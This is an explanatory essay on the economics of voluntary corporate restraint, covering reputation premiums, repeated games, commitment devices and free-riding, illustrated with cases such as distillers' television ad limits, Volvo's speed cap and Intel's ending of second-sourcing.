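# Why profit-seeking firms restrain themselves voluntarily, and when it pays

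## What voluntary restraint is and why it looks unprofitable

For almost half a century, American distillers kept spirits advertisements off television, although no law required them to. In 2020, Volvo Cars began limiting every new car it makes to 180 km/h. Three years later, England's Premier League clubs agreed to remove gambling companies' names from the front of their match shirts, also without a legal duty to do so.

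A firm restrains itself voluntarily when it gives up a lawful and profitable practice. Economists often call this self-regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) uses that term for firms that restrain their own conduct, with examples ranging from advertising limits and the control of entertainment content to voluntary pollution cuts. Writers on corporate social responsibility discuss some of the same behavior, but they usually define it as sacrificing profit in the social interest, which requires a particular motive. Voluntary restraint can have any motive. A distiller that doesn't advertise on television is restraining itself whether it is worried about children or wants to keep Congress from acting.

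A firm restrains itself voluntarily when it gives up profit beyond what the law and its contracts require, which is the standard Bénabou and Tirole (2010) set for a sacrifice in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*. Changes that save money or cost almost nothing do not count. Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, give the examples of energy-saving equipment that more than pays for itself and restaurants that donate leftover food to homeless shelters. Savings can also take years to appear. Skimping on safety raises this year's profit but invites lawsuits later, so a firm that stops skimping may only be correcting a manager's short-sightedness.

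A practice counts as profitable here if it would make the firm money with customers, rivals and governments behaving as they did before. Giving up such a practice can still pay, because their reactions may leave the firm richer. Most of the economic research is about whether they do. Reinhardt and colleagues distinguish firms that act freely from those that act reluctantly, under pressure from markets or society, but concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Both count as voluntary here as long as the pressure stops short of law.

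### One firm or several, marketing or product

Restraint is unilateral if a firm adopts it whatever its rivals do. It is a pact if several rivals adopt it together, by written code or informal understanding. Carmakers have limited top speed in both ways. *Volvo gives itself a speed limit* (Taylor, 2019) reports that Germany's carmakers long ago agreed on a limit of 250 km/h, though buyers can often have it raised. Volvo adopted its lower cap alone.

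Governments are often involved in pacts between firms. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission urged food and drink companies in April 2006 to review their advertising to children, as childhood obesity rose. The companies set up the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative that year.

Firms generally choose a different amount of restraint when they act together than when they act alone. *Self-Regulation of Pollution*, a theoretical paper, compares the two cases. In its model, under company-level codes, each firm chooses its own emission controls while it competes, considering only its own profit. Under an industry-level code, an association chooses the controls that maximise the whole industry's profit, every member adopts them, and the members then compete only on output. The association therefore considers how one member's restraint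 affects the others' profits, which a single firm has no reason to do.

What the firm gives up also matters. A marketing limit restricts how, where or to whom the firm sells a product but leaves the product unchanged. Malhotra (2019) cites the example of JUUL, the maker of nicotine vaping devices, which restricted shop sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to teenagers. A limit on a product feature changes what the buyer gets. A firm that limits advertising loses the sales the advertisements would have brought but saves the advertising budget, so its net loss is the difference between the two. A firm that limits a feature makes the product worse for buyers who wanted that feature, and some of them will go elsewhere unless rivals drop it too. Marketing limits are usually quicker to reverse, because a firm can book a campaign in weeks but may take years to restore a feature that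 engineers have designed out of a product.

### What giving up 10 a year costs

Suppose a firm permanently gives up a practice worth 10 a year (in millions, say). At 10% interest, 1 unit of profit a year from now is worth 1/1.1, or about 0.91, today. This is the discount factor, δ. The first 10 forgone, a year from now, costs the firm 10δ today, the next costs 10δ², and the whole stream adds up to 10δ/(1 − δ), which is 100. This matches the fact that 100 in the bank at 10% pays 10 a year forever. Unless somebody gives the firm at least 100 in today's money, the restraint leaves its owners poorer.

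Restraint can repay the firm through a steady 10 a year, a lump sum, or an avoided loss, and discounting makes these comparable. Suppose the firm fears a law that would cost it a further 20 a year, with the first loss six years from now. Avoiding that law for certain is worth about 124 today, so the restraint pays. But if the restraint only halves the chance of a law that was otherwise certain, it is worth 62 and the firm loses money. To break even, the firm would have to cut the chance by about 80 percentage points.

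The law seldom stops managers from making unprofitable choices of this kind, because American courts mostly defer to their business judgment. Reinhardt and colleagues cite a 1968 case in which an Illinois court let the president of the Chicago Cubs baseball team refuse to install lights for night games because he thought the games would be bad for the neighbourhood. Many economists nevertheless agree with Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that executives owe the owners as much money as they can make within the rules of society.

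Competition is the harder constraint. A firm that bears a cost its rivals avoid must raise prices, cut wages or other costs, or accept lower profits. Its share price falls, new capital becomes harder to raise, and in the long run it risks a takeover or closure. Reinhardt and colleagues list six conditions under which firms can keep producing benefits for people other than their customers, and all six involve government intervention, imperfect competition or both. In a textbook market with many identical sellers and no government, the firm does not recover the 10.

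### Who might pay it back

Customers are the obvious candidates. The reputation explanation is that they may accept a higher price if they trust the firm's promise. The extra margin this trust brings is called a price premium. A firm that sells five million units a year needs a premium of 2 per unit to recover its 10 million.

Regulators and activists reward restraint by leaving the firm alone. A legislature may put off a stricter law, or a campaign group may call off a boycott. Restraint aimed at this is called pre-emption. It can work because citizens who want a law must learn how a practice affects them and which remedies would help, then agree on a joint strategy. Maxwell and colleagues call these organising costs. If a firm removes part of the grievance, citizens may decide the rest is not worth the effort. Reinhardt and colleagues note that some firms instead go beyond the law to encourage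 a new one that less adaptable rivals will struggle to meet.

Rivals may offset the cost of a firm's restraint by changing their own behaviour, though they rarely intend to. According to the commitment explanation, when a firm visibly gives up some of its options, rivals compete less fiercely or follow its example. According to the collusion explanation, rivals that share a restraint avoid a costly contest with one another, and customers may then bear part of the cost.

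Staff may accept lower wages, and investors lower returns, because they want the firm to behave well on their behalf. Bénabou and Tirole argue that nothing, including a gift to charity, can substitute for the firm's own restraint when the aim is to stop it from doing something that the state does not stop. Staff and investors may also accept less in return for information about managers. They cannot see directly how managers will act when tempted by a shortcut, but a costly restraint can serve as a signal if other kinds of firm would not find it worth copying. Customers and regulators read such signals too, so the reward for signalling may come from any of these groups.

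It is also possible that nobody compensates the firm. The sceptical explanation is that the firm gave up little to begin with, closer to 1 a year than the supposed 10. Or the sacrifice is real and the owners bear it, perhaps because managers are using the owners' money to pursue their own idea of the good. Several of these explanations can hold at once. A firm might recover 4 a year from customers and 6 by avoiding a new law, when neither alone would be reason enough to restrain itself.

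### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of these explanations depend on what one party expects another to do, which game theory can be used to analyze. For example, two cereal makers might advertise to children, with each firm's ads mostly taking customers from the other. Both would earn more if both stopped, but each would earn the most if it advertised and the other did not.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper to that year's economics prize, gives payoffs that fit the case. Read as yearly profits, with the firm's own profit first and the rival's second, they are:

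| | Rival restrains itself | Rival advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains itself** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm advertises** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the firm earns 3 by advertising and 2 by holding back. If the rival advertises, the firm earns 1 by advertising and 0 by holding back. Advertising is better either way, so both firms advertise and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines only by the order of the payoffs. In this example, the order for each firm, from best to worst, is: advertising alone, both holding back, both advertising, and holding back alone.

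That order holds only if the firms do better when all of them show restraint than when none do. Where buyers gladly pay for a feature and no government threatens it, the firms face no dilemma. They keep the feature and would gain nothing from a pact.

### Repetition and the discount factor

The cereal makers will compete again next year, so breaking their pact now can affect their later profits. Suppose each refrains from advertising as long as the other does, but returns to advertising permanently after the first breach. A firm that breaks the pact then earns 3 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 2 every year.

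If this year's profit is counted in full, keeping the pact is worth 2/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). At 10% interest, those come to 22 and 13. Keeping the pact is worth at least as much as breaking it whenever δ is at least one half, so on these numbers the pact would hold at any interest rate up to 100%.

Real pacts are harder to sustain than that. One reason is the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the rival who would punish it. If the lag is L years, the pact holds only if δ to the power L is at least one half, which at 10% interest means a lag of about seven years at most. Another reason is that the relationship may end. The mathematician John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of ending works just like a discount rate. If the cereal makers' market has a 50% chance of disappearing each year, the effective discount factor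 drops from 0.91 to 0.45 and the pact fails. It is worse still if both firms know which year will be the last, because nobody can punish a breach in that year. Both firms will therefore advertise in the last year, so neither has anything to lose by advertising the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

A high price is also harder to sustain when more firms share the market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers n identical firms that hold up a price together, where any one of them could take the whole market for one period by undercutting the rest. Each firm compares a 1/n share of the profit in every period with all of the profit once, so the arrangement holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n. With yearly periods and 10% interest, it can hold among at most eleven firms.

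Even when the condition holds, repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each of two firms expects the other to advertise for ever, both will do so, because neither can gain by stopping alone.

### Threats and promises worth carrying out

The cereal makers' threat works because each would want to carry it out. Once its rival advertises, a firm earns 1 by advertising and 0 by not advertising. If a firm instead threatened to give its cereal away for a year after any breach, carrying out the threat would cost it more than it could win back. A rival who foresaw this would ignore the threat.

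Game theorists build this test into subgame perfection, which requires that every step of a plan, including the punishments, still be in the interest of whoever must take it when the time comes. The same test applies to promises. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave the firm worse off than keeping it. A commitment that is easy to reverse wins few concessions. The standard example, from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining, is a general who burns the bridges behind the army so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat.

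Firms can also make their restraint hard to reverse. Maxwell and colleagues mention building it into the production technology or tying the company's image to it through advertising. A logging company can even sell an environmental group the right to dictate how it cuts trees, after which the company can no longer change that decision itself.

### Free-riding

A firm free-rides when it benefits from other firms' restraint without paying for any of its own. Suppose the ten firms in an industry face the threat of a law. Each firm that restrains itself spends 10 a year and lowers the law's expected cost to every firm, including itself, by 3 a year. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 30 and spends 10, for a net gain of 20 a year. A firm that free-rides on the other nine gains 27 and spends nothing.

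A firm that restrains itself alone here spends 10 to gain 3, so the restraint may never begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats that outcome as a form of the free rider problem, although no firm is then benefiting from another's restraint. It also distinguishes cases in which people contribute money from "constraint" cases, in which they contribute by limiting their own actions, as these firms do.

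Some free-rider problems are not prisoner's dilemmas. If a firm is so large that its own restraint saves it 12 a year, it will pay the 10 even if no other firm does, and its smaller rivals will benefit without paying. Citizens who might press for a law also face a free-rider problem, since each would like the others to do the lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for citizens than for firms because there are many more citizens.

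## The reputation explanation: customers pay for restraint they can trust

A hypothetical maker of fitness watches could lawfully earn 10 million a year by selling its customers' health data, but promises not to. It sells five million watches a year, so a price premium of 2 per watch would make up for the lost income. But customers cannot tell by looking at a watch where its data goes. If the firm charged the premium and sold the data anyway, it would be 10 million a year better off until somebody found out. Customers who foresee this have no reason to pay for the promise.

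Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what price would make such a promise believable. They assume that no court enforces it and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, so the only penalty for cheating is the loss of future sales. They also assume that buyers know which firm they are dealing with and freely share what they learn, so a firm that cheats one customer soon loses them all.

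Even this penalty fails if the price only covers costs. An honest firm then never earns more than its costs, so a firm that cheats makes a profit now and gives up no future profit. Every firm would cheat. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay more than the price of an ordinary watch, so no firm offers the private one. No one is defrauded, but the many people who want a private watch can't buy one.

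A price above cost gives a firm a reason to stay honest, because it loses the yearly surplus once customers find out it has cheated. A higher price also makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat can expand its output and earn the surplus on more units. But Klein and Leffler show that, above some price, each further increase adds more to the gains from honesty than to the gains from cheating, unless a cheat could expand enormously. At 5% interest, it would have to add more than 20 times an honest firm's output. Their example of a product for which this could happen is money, which an issuer can print at almost no cost.

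Klein and Leffler compare the surplus to "protection money" that buyers pay to keep the seller honest. The surplus can survive competition, which would normally push the price down to cost. If a rival offered the same promise for less, buyers would not believe it, because at the lower price the rival would make more by cheating than by keeping its promise.

### How large the premium must be

The watchmaker's net premium, m, is what customers pay for the promise each year minus the 10 million that keeping it costs. If the firm is honest, it earns m every year, which at 10% interest is worth m/0.1 today. If it cheats, it earns m + 10 a year until customers find out after T years, and then it loses all the custom that rested on the promise. Those earnings are worth (m + 10) × [1 − (1.1)^−T]/0.1 today. Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when

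m ≥ 10 × [(1.1)^T − 1].

T is the detection lag. The amounts below are in millions a year, except for the last column.

| Detection lag | Net premium needed | Total premium, including the cost of restraint | Extra price per watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 11.0 | 2.20 |
| 5 years | 6.1 | 16.1 | 3.22 |
| 10 years | 15.9 | 25.9 | 5.19 |

The net premium more than doubles when the lag doubles, because a firm that cheats earns interest on its early gains. Raising the interest rate from 10% to 20% increases the net premium required for a five-year lag from 6.1 to 14.9. A firm that is short of cash, or whose managers care mostly about the next few years, is therefore harder to trust, because it in effect discounts future profits at a higher rate.

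Customers may not be willing to pay this much, as Klein and Leffler acknowledge. Suppose together they value privacy at 15 million a year, which is 5 million more than it costs the firm. With a one-year lag, they pay 11 million for it and both sides gain. But if the lag is five years, the promise is believable only if they pay 16.1 million, and they would rather buy the ordinary watch. So a restraint can be worth more to customers than it costs the firm and still not happen.

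### Why hidden restraint is the hardest to sustain

Some breaches are discovered almost immediately. If an American distiller had advertised on television, viewers would have seen it the same evening, and a motoring magazine can test whether a Volvo stops accelerating at 180 km/h. When the lag is close to zero, the net premium is too, so customers need to pay little more than the cost of the restraint. But a firm that quietly sells data or weakens a safety feature may escape notice for years.

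Often there is no fixed lag, only some chance of discovery each year. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to judge even after using the product. His model divides the interest rate by the chance of discovery. If customers have a one-in-five chance each year of catching the watchmaker, the net premium must be at least 10 × 0.1/0.2, or 5 million. If the chance is one in twenty, it must be at least 20 million. The premium must also be higher if customers are slow to change their minds about a firm.

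Customers will pay for a firm's restraint only if they care about it and can check it fairly soon. Whisky drinkers could easily check that distillers stayed off television, but most had no reason to pay extra for it, since any benefit went to other people, such as children. Many other marketing limits are also easy to check but do little for the buyer. Many hidden features fail because they are hard to check, even though they matter to buyers.

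A firm has more to lose if its customers buy often or buy several of its products. Klein and Leffler argue that a firm with a wide range needs a smaller premium on each product, provided that customers who feel cheated by one stop buying the others too. With a five-year lag, if the watchmaker also earned 4 million a year from phone buyers who trusted it with their data, it would need a net premium of 2.1 million on watches, instead of 6.1 million, to stay honest.

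Accidents raise the premium a firm needs to stay honest. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, points out that a product can fail even when the seller has done everything right, and that it is wasteful for buyers to abandon a good seller after bad luck. For example, hackers might steal the watchmaker's data, and customers might assume the firm had sold it. If there is a one-in-ten chance of this each year, an honest firm can expect to lose its customers eventually anyway, so it has less to gain by staying honest. With a one-year lag, the net premium it needs rises from 1.0 to 2.2 million. MacLeod suggests that paying the buyer when something goes wrong can work better than the threat to leave, because the relationship survives the accident.

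### The premium as a return on a reputation

Shapiro argues that a firm charging a premium is only earning a normal return on an earlier investment, even though it may look unusually profitable. A new firm has no record, so it must charge the price of the lowest-quality product while bearing the cost of making a better one. If customers take a year to believe a new watchmaker's promise not to sell their data, the firm forgoes 10 million in data sales that year. After that, it earns a net premium of 1 million a year, a 10% return on what it gave up.

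Two conditions fix the premium at this level. If it were lower, established firms would use up their reputations by cheating. If it were higher, new firms would enter, because building a reputation would earn more than the going rate of interest. The same reasoning applies to longer lags. A firm that gives up 10 million a year for five years before anyone believes it has invested about 61 million, including interest, and an annual premium of 6.1 million is again a 10% return.

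In Shapiro's model, the premium is only just large enough to stop a firm with a reputation from cheating. A firm that starts building a reputation only breaks even, because the later premium just offsets its early losses. An investor who compared an established firm's profits with those of its rivals would therefore overestimate the benefit of restraint unless the comparison included those losses.

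A stricter legal minimum lowers the premium because it limits how much a cheat can gain. Suppose a new, enforced law bans the sale of health data to insurers, who would have paid 6 of the 10 million. A cheat can now gain only 4 million a year. With a five-year lag, the net premium falls from 6.1 to 2.4 million, and the private watch becomes about 0.73 cheaper. The law helps customers who want privacy but hurts those who would happily have traded their data for a cheaper watch, because makers of ordinary watches can no longer use the insurers' money to keep prices down. In Shapiro's model, the best standard is strict enough to exclude products that some customers would have bought.

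The law would also reduce the value of existing reputations, in this case from 61 million to 24 million. A firm's promise is valuable partly because its competitors are free to behave badly, so the firm could have reason to oppose a law that requires only what it already does.

### Spending on a brand, and buyers who do not know the costs

Klein and Leffler expect competition to eliminate the profits that an honest firm makes. New firms want a share of those profits but cannot win customers by cutting prices, so they spend money on their brand names instead. Klein and Leffler's examples are an expensive sign, a logo and a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending is sunk, so the firm cannot get it back if it closes. It works like collateral, because a firm that cheats loses the future sales it needed to recover the money.

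Spending of this kind can also reassure buyers. A firm would hardly spend the money without expecting a large premium for years, and that premium makes honesty worthwhile. The spending does not by itself make cheating less attractive, because the money is gone whatever the firm does next. Klein and Leffler use this reasoning to explain why companies publicise the large fees they pay to celebrities. It hardly matters whether the celebrity uses the product, as long as buyers can see that the firm has spent a lot.

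Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, object that a high price reassures only buyers who know the seller's costs. If a watch costs more than others, the firm may be earning a premium it is afraid to lose, or it may just be inefficient. They also find a gap in Klein and Leffler's argument about competition. If buyers know every firm's costs and already trust certain firms, those firms gain nothing from expensive signs. They can keep their profits because newcomers, whom nobody believes, cannot take their customers.

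Rasmusen and Perri show that the spending makes sense as a signal once firms differ in ways that buyers cannot see. Suppose an ordinary watch costs every firm the same to make, but a private one costs an efficient firm 10 million a year more and an inefficient firm 20 million more. With a one-year lag, a total premium of 11 million is enough to make the efficient firm keep its promise. The inefficient firm would lose 9 million a year by keeping the promise, but could make 11 million by breaking it for a year and then disappearing. If buyers trust only firms that have visibly spent 10 million on their names, that plan no longer pays, because 11 million a year from now is worth only 10 million today. The efficient firm can just afford the spending, since its net premium of 1 million a year forever is also worth 10 million today.

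This works only if the inefficient firm has no advantage in making the cheaper version, as Rasmusen and Perri acknowledge. That is a problem for voluntary restraint, where the cost is often income that the firm gives up. If another watchmaker's data would sell for 20 million rather than 10 million, restraint costs that firm more, but it also makes more by cheating. It could spend 10 million on its name, collect 21 million above its production costs in the first year and then leave the market. To prevent this, customers would have to pay every trusted firm a net premium of 2 million, enough to keep the most tempted one honest.

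A sufficient price does not guarantee trust either. Rasmusen and Perri describe an outcome in which buyers expect every firm to cheat. Nobody pays a premium, so a firm that entered the market would have no future premium to lose and would cheat. The buyers' expectation is then correct, even though the same firms would have kept their promises if buyers had trusted them.

### When everyone knows the end is coming

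The threat of losing future sales does not restrain a firm that is about to close. Klein and Leffler note that no premium is large enough to keep a firm honest in its final year, and that if everyone knows which year that will be, trust unravels backwards from it, just as the cereal makers' pact did. They add that this happens only if the date is definite. If customers know only that the firm will not last forever, some will be unlucky enough to buy in its last year, but the promise can still be worth paying for on average.

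Trust can survive even a known final date if people are slightly unsure what kind of firm they are dealing with. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show this with a monopolist that faces a series of possible rivals, one in each of its markets. Fighting a rival costs the monopolist more than sharing the market. If rivals are certain of this, the monopolist never fights. It shares the last market because it has no later rivals to deter, so fighting in the market before that would deter no one either, and so on back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten, who set out this argument in 1978, called it a paradox because one would expect a sensible monopolist to fight early to scare off later rivals.

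Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the monopolist likes to fight. If an ordinary monopolist shared even one market, rivals would learn that it doesn't, and every later rival would enter. It therefore prefers to fight while many markets remain, and rivals who expect this stay away. It begins to give in only near the end, when it has little left to protect.

Even a tiny chance that the monopolist likes fighting can keep a rival out. Suppose a rival gains as much by entering when the monopolist shares the market as it loses when the monopolist fights. With n markets to go, the rival stays out if that chance is above (1/2)^n. When ten markets remain, a chance of one in a thousand is enough, because (1/2)^10 is 1/1,024.

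Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result by a different route. In their model, rivals suspect that the firm may be following a fixed rule and will repeat what it did before. Suppose every rival could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as it would from entering unopposed. If rivals see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is following such a rule, at most four will ever enter against a firm that always fights. If they see a one-in-a-million chance, the limit is nine. Milgrom and Roberts consider such doubts reasonable, since a firm consists of many people with different aims and may have made binding commitments that outsiders cannot see.

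Both papers mention product quality as another use for the idea. For the watchmaker, the unusual type would be a firm whose founder would not sell customers' data at any price. An ordinary firm that sold the data would reveal that it was not this type and lose its premium, so it behaves like the principled firm as long as it has enough sales ahead of it. A few truly committed firms could therefore keep many others honest. But the imitation should end when a firm is close to shutting down or leaving the market, which is a reason to be wary of old promises from a declining business. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more the more often a firm can use it, so a company that expects to launch many products should protect its reputation more carefully than one with a single product.

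The theory is better at showing that trust can survive than at predicting when it will. Kreps and Wilson admit that reputation is so powerful in their model partly because they chose a setting in which one lapse destroys it. They also suspect that a theorist could produce almost any outcome by choosing the right small initial doubt. Game theory doesn't help identify which doubts customers actually have.

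### Reputations that a whole group shares

The reasoning so far applies when customers know which firm broke its promise, but often they remember only that "fitness watches sell your data". Suppose ten equal watchmakers share a reputation, and customers pay each of them according to the average behaviour of all ten. If each receives a premium of 16 million a year and one starts to cheat, the average falls by a tenth and every firm loses 1.6 million. The cheating firm saves 10 million, far more than it loses, while the other nine lose 14.4 million between them. Klein and Leffler mention this problem briefly but avoid it by assuming that buyers can identify each firm.

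*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) examines groups in which people know only part of each member's record. If they knew nothing about individual records, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name, and if they knew everything, the group's name would not matter. With only part of the record to go on, people judge a member by the group's record as well as its own. As a result, both trust and distrust can sustain themselves. A clean record is worth keeping in a trusted group because it brings good business, but honesty earns a member of a distrusted group little because people suspect even those with clean records.

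A group can also protect its reputation by disciplining its own members. A car buyer does not know who assembled the car and cannot punish a careless worker, but the manufacturer can dismiss one. Tirole argues that the same reasoning applies to any organisation that chooses its members and can expel them. For a group of firms, this would mean inspecting one another and excluding those that cheat, so that each firm again has something of its own to lose.

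Tirole shows that a single bad episode can permanently damage a group's reputation. He models corruption in a population where new members gradually replace old ones. Suppose that for one year cheating becomes so profitable that everyone does it. Members who have cheated now have less of a reputation to protect, so they continue. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but outsiders cannot tell them apart from older members whose cheating went unnoticed, so they distrust both. A newcomer who expects this suspicion to last for many years is better off cheating too. The next newcomers then face the same suspicion, and the cheating continues long after the original offenders have gone.

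This suggests that a brief period of good behaviour may do very little for an industry recovering from a scandal. In Tirole's example, a one-year crackdown reduces cheating only during that year, because outsiders need several clean years before they will trust anyone again. He presents this as an example rather than a general law, and the result depends on how quickly the membership changes. If new members replace old ones fast enough, suspicion fades while newcomers still benefit from being honest.

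## The commitment explanation: giving up options changes what others do

Besides relying on its reputation, a firm can make a promise believable by giving up the means of breaking it, or by arranging to pay a penalty if it breaks the promise. Giving up even a good option can raise the firm's profit, because customers and rivals will behave differently when they see that the option is gone.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates the idea with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer's refusal to go higher is not convincing. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller must accept $16,000 or lose the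 sale, and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

Schelling (1980), in a book that first appeared in 1960, describes such a move as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. The numbers in one of the book's games would fit a phone maker and a charger maker whose products sell well only if they use the same plug. The phone maker's profit comes first:

| | Charger maker uses old plug | Charger maker uses new plug |
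|---|---|---|
| **Phone maker uses old plug** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Phone maker uses new plug** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

The charger maker chooses first. It knows the phone maker will copy its choice, because matching earns the phone maker 2 instead of 0 with the old plug, and 5 instead of 1 with the other. The charger maker therefore picks the old plug and earns 5, and the phone maker earns 2.

Now suppose the phone maker first signs a public contract to pay a penalty of 5 if it ever sells a phone with the old plug. Its payoffs in the top row fall to −3 and −4, so it will use the new plug whatever the charger maker does. The charger maker can then earn 1 with the old plug or 2 with the new one, so it picks the new one. By giving up a lawful, profitable product, the phone maker earns 5 instead of 2.

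### A seller that competes with its own later prices

In *Durability and Monopoly*, Coase (1972) applied similar reasoning to a firm with no rivals. He imagined a single owner of all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at the monopoly price, the owner would be tempted to sell more at a lower price. Buyers who expected this would not pay the monopoly price.

Suppose a firm makes a machine that lasts forever and costs nothing to produce. A million buyers value it at 100 each and another million at 40. Nobody needs more than one, and a benefit a year from now is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today. If the firm could commit to never selling to the second group, it would charge 100 and earn 100 million.

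If the firm cannot bind itself, it will cut the price to 40 once the first group has bought, because 40 million is better than nothing. A buyer in the first group who waits for the cut gains 60 next year, which is worth 54 today, so that buyer will pay at most 46 now. The firm earns 46 million this year and 40 million next year, which is worth 36 million today, for a total of 82 million. Selling to everyone at 40 straight away would bring in 80 million. Holding out for 100 doesn't work if the firm can make a new offer every year, because buyers know that after a year without sales it would face the same choice again.

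The promise is therefore worth 18 million to the firm, which gives up later sales worth 36 million but collects 54 million more from the first group. Buyers lose more than the firm gains, because the first group pays the extra 54 million and the second group goes without a machine that costs nothing to make.

The problem gets worse if the firm can change its price more often. With monthly price changes, buyers lose very little by waiting, and the firm earns only about 80.2 million. Coase conjectured that if a seller could revise its price often enough, the price would drop almost to cost at once. The result is less extreme in this example, where no buyer values the machine at less than 40. The firm can avoid this problem by leasing the machines instead of selling them. It then serves the same customers each year and is never left with only the reluctant ones.

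*Durable Goods Monopoly with Free Disposal* (2025) applies Coase's problem to data brokers. It points out that consumers' tastes change slowly and that a company has no use for a second copy of the same profile. A marketing list is therefore much like a durable machine. A company that refuses today's price can expect the broker to adjust its offer, so the broker competes with its own later offers.

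### An entrant that stays small

Rivals may also respond to a commitment. *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars* (Gelman and Salop, 1982) shows how an entrant can gain by limiting its own capacity. Suppose an established firm serves 100 customers who would each pay up to 100, and ignore its costs. The customers prefer its product at equal prices but will switch to anything cheaper. An entrant charges 80. The established firm can keep its price at 100 and lose as many customers as the entrant can serve, or it can cut its price to 80 and keep them all.

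| Customers the entrant can serve | Established firm earns by staying at 100 | Established firm earns by matching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| 30 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| No limit | 0 | 8,000 |

An entrant with room for 10 customers makes 800 in revenue because the established firm does better by ignoring it, but an entrant with room for 30 sells nothing.

At any price below 100, the established firm tolerates an entrant that can serve no more customers than 100 minus that price. At 80, the limit is 20 customers. If the entrant adds capacity for one more, the established firm matches the price and takes every sale. A lower price lets the entrant serve more customers because matching it would cost the established firm more. Even an inefficient entrant can survive this way. If each unit costs it 60, its best plan is to serve 20 customers at 80, for a profit of 400, although the established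 firm could undercut it at any time.

The plan fails if the established firm can offer discounts only to the customers the entrant is trying to win. Gelman and Salop therefore think it works best where those customers are hard to identify. In *Judo Economics in Markets with Asymmetric Firms*, Cracau finds that the entrant may not need to limit its capacity at all if the two firms differ enough in cost or quality.

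Gelman and Salop's evidence, which comes from airlines, is mixed. Members of the International Air Transport Association, the big scheduled carriers, responded to charter airlines only once the charters had become significant. In 1978, TWA wanted to cut both its fare and its number of seats between Chicago and Los Angeles. It told regulators that its rivals would gain passengers as a result, but Continental Airlines said it would have to match the fare. In the winter of 1981–82, Continental cut the price of its one-stop flights across the country. It had a small market share and few seats, so the model predicts that larger airlines would not respond, but they matched the fare even on their nonstop flights.

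A Continental spokesman protested that matching was not in the rivals' own interest. Gelman and Salop accept that the episode contradicts their model. The rivals may have matched because they did not believe Continental would stay small, since an airline can add flights fairly easily.

### Which promises are hardest to undo

Removing a feature from a product's design is among the hardest commitments to reverse, because a new design may require new tools, a new advertising campaign or a new trademark. Gelman and Salop argue that it can be more convincing than building a small factory, which a firm may enlarge in secret or supplement by buying from subcontractors. Schelling suggests that two firms that want to stay out of each other's markets may each have to redesign their products to be unsuitable for the other's customers. A more fundamental design change binds the firm more firmly. German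 carmakers' 250 km/h limit does little to bind them if they can raise it for a customer who asks.

Licensing a second supplier is also hard to undo, because another firm then holds the right to sell the product. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, explain why a monopolist might invite competition in this way. Suppose, ignoring interest and the cost of making the chip, that a computer maker must spend 60 to design its product around a new chip, which will then be worth 50 a year to it for two years. Once the computer maker has spent the 60, a sole supplier can charge it the full 50 in the second year. Even if the chip were free in the first year, the computer maker would lose 10, so it never adopts the chip and the supplier earns nothing.

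If the supplier instead licenses a competitor to start selling in the second year, competition will push that year's price down to cost, which here is zero. The computer maker can then pay 40 in the first year and break even, so the supplier earns 40. The licence is worthwhile only because the design cost is large. If it were 20, the supplier could charge 30 in the first year and 50 in the second, capturing the chip's full value after the design cost without a competitor. Farrell and Gallini show more generally that a commitment to later competition can raise profit when customers' set-up costs are large, but typically adds nothing when they are small.

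Chip makers used to license second suppliers routinely. Microprocessor Report (2009) notes that government agencies and other important customers often required it. These customers may have worried more about reliability than price. Dave House, who had managed Intel's microprocessor business, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008) that early production was unpredictable and quality was often poor. Buyers wanted another source in case the first one failed.

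Intel ended the practice in 1986, when it became the sole supplier of its 386 processor. It made the chip in several of its own plants, which protected customers against a fire or an earthquake but not against a price rise. Customers bought it anyway, because many had already written expensive software for earlier Intel chips and the 386 could run it. Intel therefore had less need to reassure them, and a lot to lose by sharing the market. Slater (1992) calls its position the most lucrative monopoly the semiconductor business had ever seen. By early 1992, its rival AMD had captured roughly 40% of the 386 market.

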